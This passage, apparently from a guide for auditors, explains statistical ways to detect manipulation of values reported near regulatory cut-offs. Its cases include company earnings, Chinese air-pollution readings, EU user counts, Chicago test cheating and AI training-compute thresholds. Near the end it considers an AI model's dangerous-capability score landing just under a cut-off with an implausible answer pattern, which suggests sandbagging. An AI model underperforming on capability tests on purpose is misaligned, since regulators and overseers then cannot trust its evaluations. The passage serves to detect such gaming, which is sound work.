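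AI rules overlap in the same way. California, New York and Illinois all set their cut-offs at 10^26 operations. So did the American AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the government later withdrew (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Even if several developers had clearly stopped just below 10^26, an auditor would not know which of these rules they had in mind.

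A company's internal rules can also cause bunching. Suppose the company in the invented example refunds customers after any incident that scores 7.0 or more. Staff who want to save money on refunds would then produce the same bunching as staff who want to avoid the regulator. To separate the two motives, the auditor can look for records to which only one rule applies. For example, incidents on the company's free products might have to be reported to the regulator but never lead to refunds. If their scores don't bunch, the refunds are the better explanation.

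### Real changes and permitted choices

Incident severity rarely has a second count as good as the French payroll records, but some of the inputs may be recorded independently. The invented log had 19 more incidents than expected with scores of 6.80–6.84. Suppose the scoring formula adds 0.4 once an outage has lasted an hour. Engineers who know this might work harder to restore the service within 55 minutes, which is real avoidance and benefits customers. Or the outages might have lasted 80 minutes and someone entered 55. The severity scores would be the same in both cases, but the automatic server records would show the longer outages in the second.

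Measurement discretion is harder to recognise because two different figures for the same event can both be correct. For example, the scoring rules might let staff time an outage from either the first server error or the first customer complaint, which usually comes later. The same outage might then last 65 minutes by one method and 50 by the other. An auditor who checks a single incident would find nothing wrong with the lower figure.

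Over many incidents, the auditor can check whether the choice of starting time depends on the resulting score. Suppose staff used the later starting time for 12% of all incidents, but for 60% of those that would otherwise have scored between 7.0 and 7.3. The difficulty of deciding when an outage began shouldn't depend on the final score. The auditor can also rescore the whole log using the same rule for choosing the starting time. If the surplus of scores just below 7.0 disappears, the choice of starting time probably caused it. Otherwise, the auditor has to look at the inputs.

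Some metrics leave much more room for such choices than others, an issue that came up in a recent debate between two AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Because loss falls as models improve, the favourable side of such a limit is above it.

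In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, one drawback is that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. This would barely hurt their business, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Understating a finished model's scores on capability tests would require either a worse product or a false report, which an auditor has a better chance of catching.

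The same argument applies to other metrics. If a company can move a number easily and within the rules, bunching is weak evidence of lying, because the company had an easier option. Bunching is more worrying when the product has not changed and the company could have moved the number only by damaging the product or falsifying a record.

### The missing small losses

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether managers cause the bunching in company profits. In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev (1997) divided American companies' yearly earnings by their market value at the start of the year, and found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They estimated that 30 to 44% of the companies that would have made a small loss had managed their earnings to show a profit instead.

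In *Earnings Management? The Shapes of the Frequency Distributions of Earnings Metrics Are Not Evidence Ipso Facto* (2005), Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton objected that dividing earnings by share price could itself create the gap. They found that investors put a lower price on companies with small losses than on companies with equally small profits. Dividing by this lower price moves the small losses further from zero.

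This effect can be strong, as an example with made-up prices shows. If each bin is half a percent of the share price wide and profitable companies' shares cost $20, the bin just above zero contains profits of up to 10 cents per share. If loss-making companies' shares cost $5, the bin just below zero contains losses of up to 2.5 cents per share. Even if every amount of profit or loss per share were equally common, the bin above zero would hold four times as many companies.

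Durtschi and Easton also blamed sample selection. Such studies include a company only if the database has its share price from the start of the year, and this requirement excluded companies with small losses more often than companies with small profits. They found no shortage of small losses in earnings per share that had not been divided by the share price. They defended and extended the argument in a second article in 2009.

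Taxes are another innocent explanation, which William Beaver, Maureen McNichols and Karen Nelson (2007) explored in *An Alternative Interpretation of the Discontinuity in Earnings Distributions*. Companies pay tax on their profits but often get less tax relief on losses of the same size. At a tax rate of 25%, pre-tax profits between zero and $1 million become after-tax profits between zero and $750,000, so they are packed a third more densely. Losses that get no relief stay where they were. This creates a jump in the number of companies at zero, even if the accounts are honest.

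Those who blame managers for the gap had good replies. In *Earnings Management and Accounting Income Aggregation* (2007), John Jacob and Bjorn Jorgensen reasoned that managers care most about the official financial year. They added up quarterly earnings over other twelve-month periods, such as one ending three months before the official year. If scaling or selection had caused the gap, it should have been about as large in those periods, but it was clearest in the official year.

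Burgstahler and Chuk found the jumps at zero, described earlier, in dollar earnings that hadn't been divided by market value, so dividing by share price can't be the whole explanation.

In *Evidence That the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity Has Disappeared*, Thomas Gilliam, Frank Heflin and Jeffrey Paterson (2015) found that the gap disappeared after 2002, the year of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The Act tightened the supervision of auditors and made executives certify their companies' accounts. Researchers were still dividing by market value and selecting companies in the same way, so it's hard to see why a gap caused only by those steps would disappear.

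Managers probably caused a good part of the original gap, but the 30 to 44% estimate is less secure than it looked in 1997. The dispute also shows that even a very large jump can take a lot of work to interpret. Nobody doubted that the original data, which covered thousands of companies, had too few small losses.

AI metrics that are ratios can have the same problem. For example, a rule might apply to services with more than 200,000 conversations a month and set a cut-off at 5 serious errors per million conversations. A service with 205,000 conversations and one error has a rate of 4.9. Every service with exactly one error will have a rate below 5, because the rule leaves out services with fewer conversations. If small services are the most common, their rates will bunch just below the cut-off even if nobody has manipulated them. The auditor can discover this by looking at the numbers of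 errors and conversations separately.

### Training compute near 10^25 and 10^26

Public figures on training compute are too incomplete and too rough to show whether developers avoid the legal cut-offs. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that the research group Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Epoch AI's middle projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. These counts and forecasts cover models above a cut-off and give little information about models just below it.

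Public compute data is also incomplete. Epoch AI's data had a known compute value for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023. Its collection includes models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used or otherwise important, so it covers smaller models less well, and it omits models that companies never reveal. If developers were less willing to disclose compute on one side of a cut-off, that alone could create a jump in the public figures or hide one.

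The available figures are mostly estimates by outsiders, and they can be far off. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had thought Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's recent statement about its compute, he considered a figure about four times lower plausible, which would move the models from well above 10^26 to somewhat below it. This is one person's informed guess, but it shows how easily an estimate can fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.

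Errors of this size would hide even very strong bunching. Suppose 100 models had each used exactly 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and that outsiders' estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The chance that an estimate falls between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 is then

Φ(ln(10/9.5) / ln 2) − Φ(ln(9/9.5) / ln 2) ≈ 0.06

Only about six of the 100 models would appear in the band just below the cut-off, and about 47 would appear above it. A histogram of such estimates would look smooth whether or not developers were aiming for the cut-off. To test for bunching, an auditor needs the developers' own numbers, and preferably the logs.

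In a rare first-hand account, Anthropic's Kaplan stated on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. Because he said "most", some models may have exceeded that number. backslashN notes a later clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

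Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms, which let developers get the same performance from a smaller training run. This is an alternative to avoidance, which someone might suspect because 10^26 is also the number in California's law. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of performance that took 3 × 10^26 operations one year would take 5 × 10^25 the next. A new model could therefore match an older one's performance and fall below the cut-off, even if nobody had considered the law.

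Research inside Anthropic has also sped up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR concluded that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. The assessment did not test whether Anthropic kept its training runs below a legal limit. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to check the compute figures.

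The two explanations would produce different distributions of training compute. A developer that wanted to avoid the law would gain nothing by going far below 10^26, so we would expect totals such as 9.5 × 10^25 and training runs that stopped earlier than planned. Better algorithms would reduce compute for models of every size, including small ones far below any compute threshold. The phrase "considerably fewer" fits the better-algorithms explanation, but only a list of the actual totals could show which explanation is right.

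Anthropic's position on the law also makes avoidance seem less likely. Since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering the cut-off for large developers to 10^25. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. A company trying to stay outside the rules would have little reason to ask for a lower cut-off. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other developer has chosen its training totals to avoid a legal cut-off.

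Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and companies need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Under the EU guidelines, some of this work counts towards a model's total, but exploratory research does not. If a company uses more compute on experiments to find better algorithms, its total for each model may fall while its overall use of compute rises. To tell whether the lower totals reflect better algorithms or work mislabelled as exploratory, an auditor needs to know what the jobs labelled as experiments did.

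### Adding up work recorded in pieces

One activity can also appear in the records as several smaller ones, for example when engineers stop and resume a training run. The auditor therefore has to add up linked jobs before testing for bunching. If three jobs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP trained the same model one after another, they count as a single run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Engineers divide runs into pieces for many ordinary reasons. Hardware fails, other teams need the processors, and long runs usually save their progress so they can be resumed later. If these are the reasons, the number of pieces should rise gradually with the size of the run. A jump from typically two pieces in runs just under 10^25 to nine in runs just over it would be harder to explain.

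An auditor can also add up too much. If the auditor combines two unrelated models because the same team trained them, the total may exceed a cut-off that neither model reached. Similarly, outages that share a cause may count as one serious incident or several minor ones, depending on how the reporting rule defines an incident.

An auditor can link jobs within one company's records fairly easily if the records are complete. A cloud provider or other outsider will find this harder, because it may see only the computing work. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, examined whether providers could recognise work that a developer had split or modified to avoid regulation. They proposed a detection method, analysed it against a range of adversaries, and concluded that detection is probably feasible and practical. Their conclusion depends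 on their assumptions about what providers can do, and they warn that future changes in AI computing could invalidate the method.

### Four checks in order

An auditor who finds bunching can start with the easiest check and stop once an innocent cause adequately explains it. To test whether people responded to the rule, the auditor can look for similar bunching at placebo cut-offs, where no rule applies, and check whether the bunching moved when the cut-off did. A second data source and the documented measurement method help show whether people reported a false value or really changed what was measured.

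1. Repeat the test at placebo cut-offs. In the invented log, the density test gave a t-value of −2.56 at 7.0, with a bandwidth of one point. The auditor could run the same test at every tenth of a point from 2.0 to 5.8 and from 8.3 to 9.0, which keeps the band around 7.0 out of every calculation. This gives 47 placebo tests. If two of them have t-values at least as far from zero, the real cut-off is among the top three of 48, or the top 6%. That is much less impressive than the 1% probability from the standard formula. Neighbouring tests share many incidents, so even the 6% is only a rough figure.

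2. Look for a time when the cut-off moved. If the regulator lowers it from 7.0 to 6.0, a surplus that comes from the reporting duty should disappear below 7.0 and a new one should form below 6.0. If the surplus stays at 6.8, the scoring formula is a more likely cause. In the EU, a change to the 10^25 limit would allow a similar comparison, especially with training runs that had finished before anyone expected the change. New York and Illinois will offer a poorer one when their laws take effect in January 2027, because California already uses the same compute cut-off. The auditor also has to check that nobody changed the data at the same time. The French spike at 49 shrank in one official data set from 2008, but only because the statistics office had begun to correct the declared headcounts. And even a surplus that follows the cut-off perfectly could come from real avoidance, measurement discretion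 or false reporting.

3. Compare the reported values with a second source that the reporting team does not control. The two sources should use the same definition, period and unit. If the second source has the same bunching, real avoidance becomes more likely, and the auditor can look for the change in the activity itself. If it has no bunching, the auditor should first find out how accurate it is. A payroll record can be wrong by one or two people, but a rough estimate of compute can be wrong by a factor of four, which would hide the bunching anyway. A repeat measurement of some of the cases can help if no second source is accurate enough.

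4. Recalculate the reported value with the method that the company documented. Take the earlier example of a developer that reported 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the other permitted method gave 1.04 × 10^25. If its records reproduce the lower figure, and it chose the method before it knew either result, there is little to object to, especially as the EU accepts estimates within 30%. If it calculated both and then picked the lower one, the auditor should record this as measurement discretion and ask whether the lower figure really was the developer's best estimate. If the documented method gives 1.6 × 10^25 with the developer's own inputs, the choice of method can't explain the report, and the developer has to show where 9.6 × 10^24 came from.

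## Comparing reports with the reporter's own history

A density test needs many values around one cut-off, but some companies report only one number every month or every six months. The test also misses a company that lowers every value by the same amount. In both cases, the auditor can compare the company's reports with its earlier ones. If a figure that has stayed around 100 for years suddenly settles at 94, the date of the change is often a clue to its cause.

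### A running sum of small deviations

Suppose another company reports how many harmful outputs its chatbot produces per million conversations. During a baseline period, the monthly rate averages 100, with a standard deviation of 4, which is about what chance alone would produce with six million conversations a month. A new rule then requires extra testing of any service with a rate of 96 or more, and the company's rate falls to 94.

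A single month at 94 means little, because an honest rate would be that low about one month in fifteen. Several such months in a row are much less likely. The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the shortfalls:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + (baseline mean − x(t))/σ − k)

Here x(t) is the rate reported for month t and σ is the standard deviation in the baseline period. The allowance k stops small deviations from adding up. Auditors usually set it to half the shift, in standard deviations, that they want to detect quickly. The sum can't fall below zero, so a run of high months can't offset a later drop.

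With k = 0.5, each month at 94 adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the sum. If the auditor has set the alarm at 5, it goes off in the fifth month. Real figures would be noisier, but five months that average 94 can give the same result:

| Month | Reported rate | Added to the sum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 92 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 97 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 93 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
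| 5 | 93 | 1.25 | 5.00 |

None of these months is more than two standard deviations below the baseline, so an auditor checking each one separately would probably have passed them all. The plan should specify whether a sum of exactly 5 triggers an alarm. In the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the sum has to exceed the limit, which would delay this alarm until the sixth month.

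The sum, S, also gives a rough estimate of the new level. If S has been above zero for N months, the estimate is the baseline mean minus σ × (k + S/N), which here is 100 − 4 × (0.5 + 5/5) = 94.

### False alarms, seasons and bad baselines

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that, with these settings, a CUSUM that checks for shifts in both directions gives a false alarm once in 465 readings on average. Checking only for drops roughly doubles the average interval to 930 readings, or almost 78 years of monthly reports. But a regulator that tracks 200 such series would still get a false alarm about every five months.

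The main advantage over simpler rules is speed. The chapter compares the CUSUM with a chart that flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean:

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Average readings until alarm, CUSUM | Average readings until alarm, three-sigma rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Ten readings take less than a year to collect from monthly reports but five years from half-yearly ones. The method is therefore too slow to be of much use for the user counts that platforms publish every six months, unless the shift is very large.

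These figures hold only if the auditor knows the true baseline mean. If the auditor estimates it from twelve months of data, the estimate has a standard error of 4/√12, or about 1.15. If the estimate is too high by that much, the average time to a false alarm falls from about 930 months to about 110. Two or three years of baseline data are much safer, provided the company used the same method throughout. The best baseline period ends before anyone at the company knew about the cut-off.

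Trends cause false alarms too. If the chatbot really improves and its rate falls by half a point every month, the sum reaches 5 in the thirteenth month without any manipulation. Seasonal changes in use can have a similar effect. For example, a homework assistant may produce fewer harmful outputs in August because different people are using it. The usual solution is to fit the trend and the monthly pattern on the baseline data and run the CUSUM on what is left over. The auditor shouldn't refit the trend as new reports come in, because the trend would then gradually absorb the drop.

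A worse problem arises if the company had already manipulated the baseline. If the true rate was 106 all along and the company always reported about 100, there is no shift to detect. Running the sum in the other direction can help, because the reports should rise when the manipulation stops, which might happen when a new manager arrives or somebody else takes over the measurement.

### Searching for the date of a break

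An auditor who receives four years of reports at once may not know when to expect a change. One solution is to try every possible date. For each month, the auditor compares the average before it with the average after it:

t = (mean before − mean after) / (σ × √(1/m + 1/(n − m)))

where n is the number of reports and m the number before the date. The date with the largest t is the best candidate for the break. If the rate dropped from 100 to 94 after 30 of 48 months, t at that date would be about 5.

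The largest of several dozen t-values is often above 2 by chance, so the usual limit of 2 is too low. A limit of around 3 is about right if the auditor leaves out dates in the first and last few months, where one of the averages is based on very few reports. A more direct method is to shuffle the 48 reports randomly a thousand times and repeat the whole search each time. If fewer than 50 of the shuffled series have a maximum t-value as large as the real one, chance would produce such a break less than 5% of the time. Shuffling works only after the auditor has removed the trend and seasonal pattern, and it overstates the evidence for a break if neighbouring months tend to be alike.

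Finding the date of a break doesn't explain it. Companies change their software, staff and products all the time, so an auditor who then looks for an event near that date will nearly always find one. The evidence is much stronger if the auditor chooses the date before testing for a break, such as the day a rule took effect or a new monitor was installed. There is then only one date to test, and the auditor can predict the direction of the change from the suspected cause. The evidence is stronger still if a related series that nobody had a reason to manipulate shows no break on that date. Air pollution data from China meet all of these conditions unusually well.

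### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

From 2000, Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index, which local officials calculated and the central government could not realistically check. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". From 2003, a city could qualify as a national "environmental protection model city" only if at least 80% of the days in a year were blue-sky days. The threshold rose to 85% in 2007.

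*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) studied 37 large cities from June 2000 to October 2009. The air pollution index was 99 on 1,367 city-days and 100 on 1,005, but 101 on only 509. The pattern could be much more blatant in individual cities. Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* describes the work of the environmental consultant Steven Andrews, who found that Chengdu had 52 days just under the limit in 2007 and none just over it.

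Using McCrary's test, Chen and colleagues found that days just above the limit were about a third less common than days just below it in 2000–2002. In 2003–2006, after the blue-sky target came in, they were about 60% less common. The gap widened, as one would expect if officials were responding to the target.

The change was smaller, though, when they converted the index back into concentrations of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide), which determined the index on most days. The shortage then grew only from about 40% to about 50%. The jump therefore seems to have existed well before the 2003 target, so the earlier years are a poor baseline for honest reporting.

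Chen and colleagues also looked at which cities had most to gain. At the end of September, some cities had nearly reached the target, while others needed most of the remaining days to be blue. In the year a city won the award, needing 60% of the remaining days to be blue instead of 10% made it 6.2 percentage points more likely to report a PM10 value just below the limit on a given day. This is a large effect, because only about 6% of all days in the data fell in that range. There was no clear effect in the years after the award.

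Yet the overall jump at 100 was about as large after cities had won the award as before, so the award can't have been the only motive. Ghanem and Zhang (2014) describe another in *Effortless Perfection*. The central government also graded cities on their environment every year, and in the later 2000s a city got full marks for air quality if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days. Officials' chances of promotion depended partly on such results.

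Ghanem and Zhang obtained the confidential daily concentrations behind the index for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. Using concentrations avoided the jumps that the formula for converting them into index points can itself create. The formula creates no such jump for PM10 at 100, because one index point corresponds to 2 micrograms per cubic metre on both sides. They found a suspicious jump in PM10 in 61 cities, or 55% of those they tested, compared with about six expected by chance at the 5% level. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day was blue, showed no such pattern.

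Cities could have stayed below the cut-off by actually cutting pollution, because they sometimes closed factories or restricted fuels to meet their targets. But Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would not produce a sharp jump at the cut-off. A city can reduce its emissions, but it can't control the wind precisely enough to turn a reading of 101 into 99. Chen and colleagues found no jump in satellite measurements of haze, which supports this argument.

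*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were manipulated. These estimates rely on the pattern around the limit, so they would miss a city that subtracted a fixed amount from every reading.

### When the readings went straight to Beijing

A later reform made it possible to detect that kind of manipulation. Local bureaus used to collect the readings and pass them on without outside validation, so they could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number. The reform had stations send their readings to the central government in real time. The first group of cities had to switch by 1 January 2013 and the second by 1 January 2014. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so a city that had been reporting accurately should have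 reported about the same pollution the day after the switch as the day before.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, collected the exact date of the switch for 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations. They fitted each station's PM10 trend before and after that date and measured the gap between the two trends at the switch, after removing the effects of weather, season and permanent differences between stations.

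Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch, but the satellite measure didn't change. These results are hard to explain except by under-reporting before the switch.

Greenstone and colleagues also tested several innocent explanations:

- Cities could switch before the deadline, so some might have chosen a cleaner season to hide the change. In the 84 cities that switched on the deadline itself, the rise was even larger, at 57 micrograms.
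- Pollution in China is worst in winter, and both deadlines fell on 1 January. The researchers therefore compared stations that switched in January 2013 with the nearest stations that switched a year later. Reported PM10 was still about 24 to 32% higher over the following year.
- The new system required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily average instead of 12. This stricter rule couldn't account for the jump.

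The rise varied greatly between cities. Of the 74 cities with continuous data, 33 had a statistically significant rise, and in 12 the rise exceeded 75 micrograms. Under-reporting was generally worse in poorer and more polluted cities. The researchers found no bunching at the air quality limits after the switch.

This design is useful to an auditor because it measures manipulation far from the cut-off. A city that lowered a reading from 180 to 140 gained no blue-sky day and left no trace just below 100, but the switch would still reveal the manipulation. An AI regulator could make a similar comparison if it began receiving incident records directly from companies' servers. It would need to keep the old severity scale for a while, because changing the scale at the same time could also change the scores.

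The new monitor may not stay independent. Chinese local officials interfered with the automatic stations, for example by spraying water near the sensors. The central government responded in 2016 by handing the stations to private firms. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found that cities then began to give other government contracts to the firm that ran their stations. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%.

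After a city signed one of these contracts, its stations reported less pollution, while the satellite data again showed no change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that this undid 65% to 130% of any improvement from the reform in those cities. An auditor therefore can't treat all data reported after a new monitor arrives as a clean baseline, and should keep comparing it with an outside series. Pollution audits in India had a related problem with auditors who depended on the firms they inspected.

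### User counts close to 45 million

User counts under the EU's Digital Services Act give auditors much less data, with only two figures a year. ChatGPT's search function has the best-documented series among AI products. The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, the fourth from Search Engine Journal, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

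| Figure for | Average monthly EU users | Change from previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | – |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | × 3.7 |
| Published October 2025 | 120.4 million | × 2.9 |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million | × 1.3 |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | × 1.2 |

The second figure was 8% below the 45 million limit for "very large" services. This is less suspicious than it might look on its own, because a series that grows this fast has to pass through the range just below the limit at some point. If the average grew at a steady rate from 41.3 to 120.4 million over six months, it would have taken less than three weeks to get from 40.5 to 45 million. A half-yearly figure has about a one in ten chance of falling in that range, which isn't very unusual when many services report.

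OpenAI's next figure is better evidence. A company that wanted to stay under the limit would have reported something like 43 million and then 44 million, but OpenAI reported 120.4 million. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, its first designation of an AI chatbot.

A count that levelled off just under 45 million would be more suspicious if the company's paying subscribers and web traffic in the EU kept growing as before. The auditor should then check whether the company had recently changed its definition of a user. For example, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million people who used ChatGPT's search function are only some of its EU users. ChatGPT can answer many questions without searching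 the web, so a change in how often it searches could change the count even if the number of people using it stayed the same.

Telegram's series is harder to interpret because a figure is missing. Telegram reported 41 million EU users, 9% below the limit, and then gave no figure in a later update. The Commission examined how Telegram had counted its users. Without the missing figure, the series can't show whether the count stopped growing just below the limit or passed it. The analysis plan should therefore treat a missing report as a reason to request the underlying account records, especially when the last figure was close to the cut-off.

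Roblox, a gaming platform, estimated its average at 46.6 million, according to Search Engine Journal, which put it above the limit of 45 million. The Commission designated it on the same day as ChatGPT. A reduction of 3.5% would have put Roblox below the limit, and a company could probably have achieved that by changing its rules for removing duplicate accounts. The figure is therefore mild evidence that Roblox did not choose its method to avoid designation. Its next reports still deserve attention, because the Commission can withdraw a designation if a service stays below the limit for a whole year.

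### Checking counts against the population

When a series is too short to test, the auditor can still check whether its values are possible. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) did this for the country-level user counts that eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025. They divided each count by the sum of the country's population, its active enterprises and its average monthly number of foreign tourists. The sum includes enterprises because companies can count as users under the Act. It is meant as a generous upper limit, so a ratio well above 1 would be surprising.

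YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, where the researchers counted 18 million residents, 8.5 million enterprises and 2 million tourists, which gives a ratio of 1.65. Instagram and X also had unusually high ratios in some countries.

Google, which owns YouTube, complained in its report that the Commission had given no precise guidance on counting. It also suggested that privacy protections might stop it from recognising one person on several devices. Trujillo and colleagues found this unconvincing because the published figures covered signed-in users. Google itself had stated that the count should generally not exceed the population plus the number of enterprises.

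There is no reason to suspect YouTube of trying to stay below 45 million, since its Dutch count alone exceeds that. But its error shows that a platform's method can overstate one country's users by at least 65%, so readers can infer very little about the true number from a gap of a few per cent between a total and the limit.

ChatGPT search passes the same kind of check, because 185.6 million users would be about 41% of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. A service that had 60 million users and reported 44 million would also pass, because an upper limit can only catch counts that are too high. To detect under-counting, the auditor needs a lower limit from a source the reporting team doesn't control. If a service reports 44 million monthly users but app stores and payment companies recorded 50 million different EU customers for it in an average month, the reported count is too low.

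## Checking whether the details behind a score fit the score

The checks so far have treated each reported value as a single number. But a test score is a total over many questions, and someone can get the total onto the desired side of a cut-off and still leave an implausible pattern of answers. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any AI model that passes at least 20 of 100 questions on a test of dangerous capabilities, and two models each pass 18. One passes mostly easy questions, while the other fails most of the easy ones and passes several of the hardest. The second pattern is odd because a model that can solve the hard questions should manage the easy ones. Identical strings of answers from test-takers who worked separately are another warning sign.

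This kind of check can work on a single reported score, unlike a density test. But the auditor needs the individual answers and a good idea of what normal answers look like.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on multiple-choice tests in Chicago's public schools, for example by changing pupils' answers. From 1996, the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. The researchers used every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, in about 1,000 classes per grade each year, whereas the evidence against teachers in New York was the surplus of scores at the pass mark.

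They combined two signals. The first was an unexpected jump in a class's scores that disappeared a year later. They ranked all classes from 0 to 1 by their average gain and calculated

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)² = 1.71, while a class that ranks 0.50 both years gets 0.50. If an excellent teacher had caused the first year's jump, the pupils should have kept more of their gains.

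The second signal was a suspicious set of answers, which Jacob and Levitt measured in four ways. They searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance, and measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall. They also checked whether the similarity varied unusually from question to question, and whether pupils had missed easy questions but answered hard ones correctly.

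Either signal can occur in an honest class, but the two should rarely occur together. Large swings in scores were only slightly more common in classes with more suspicious answers, except in the most suspicious classes, where they were far more common. Jacob and Levitt extended the trend from the ordinary classes and counted the surplus above it as cheating, much as the bunching estimator extends a curve across a gap. They estimated that cheating occurred in 4 to 5% of classes each year. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes as a placebo test, the estimate fell to about zero.

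The true share was probably higher, because the method missed many cases when the researchers tested it on real answer sheets they had altered. When they corrected the same six consecutive answers for half a class, it detected fewer than 60% of cases. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, it detected only 4%. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes with good teachers, in which half the pupils had really learned enough to answer six more questions.

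In 2002 the school district let Jacob and Levitt try the method on new results. Staff from the district's central office retested 117 classes under close supervision a few weeks after the original exam (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Pupils normally gain about 15 points in a school year.

| Classes retested | Change in reading score | Change in maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | −16.2 | −10.7 |
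| No large gain, suspicious answers | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | −2.3 | −2.3 |

Pupils may try less hard on a retest that doesn't count, but that should have lowered scores in the comparison classes too. The district investigated 29 classes with especially large drops and later began disciplinary action against some staff.

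The retest also showed which clues were most useful. Other things equal, classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than classes with less suspicious answers. For identical blocks of answers, which look incriminating, the difference was only about 3 points and barely distinguishable from zero.

Indonesia later moved its national school exams from paper to computers to stop cheating. Average scores fell by 0.5 standard deviations, according to *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (2024). An earlier version of the study, *From Cheating to Learning*, reports that scores fell more in schools whose answer patterns had suggested cheating.

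### The probability of a pattern

Person-fit statistics are the counterpart of Jacob and Levitt's best clue for individual test-takers. They measure how unusual someone's passes and failures are for a person of their ability. One of the most popular is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams described in 1985.

The calculation starts with a model of the chance that a test-taker with ability θ passes question j:

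Pⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

Here bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. Researchers estimate both from the answers of many test-takers. If xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

l = Σ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

A lower value means a less probable pattern. But l also gets lower as the test gets longer, so the auditor subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation:

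l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

E(l) = Σ [Pⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − Pⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

Var(l) = Σ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) [ln(Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ))]²

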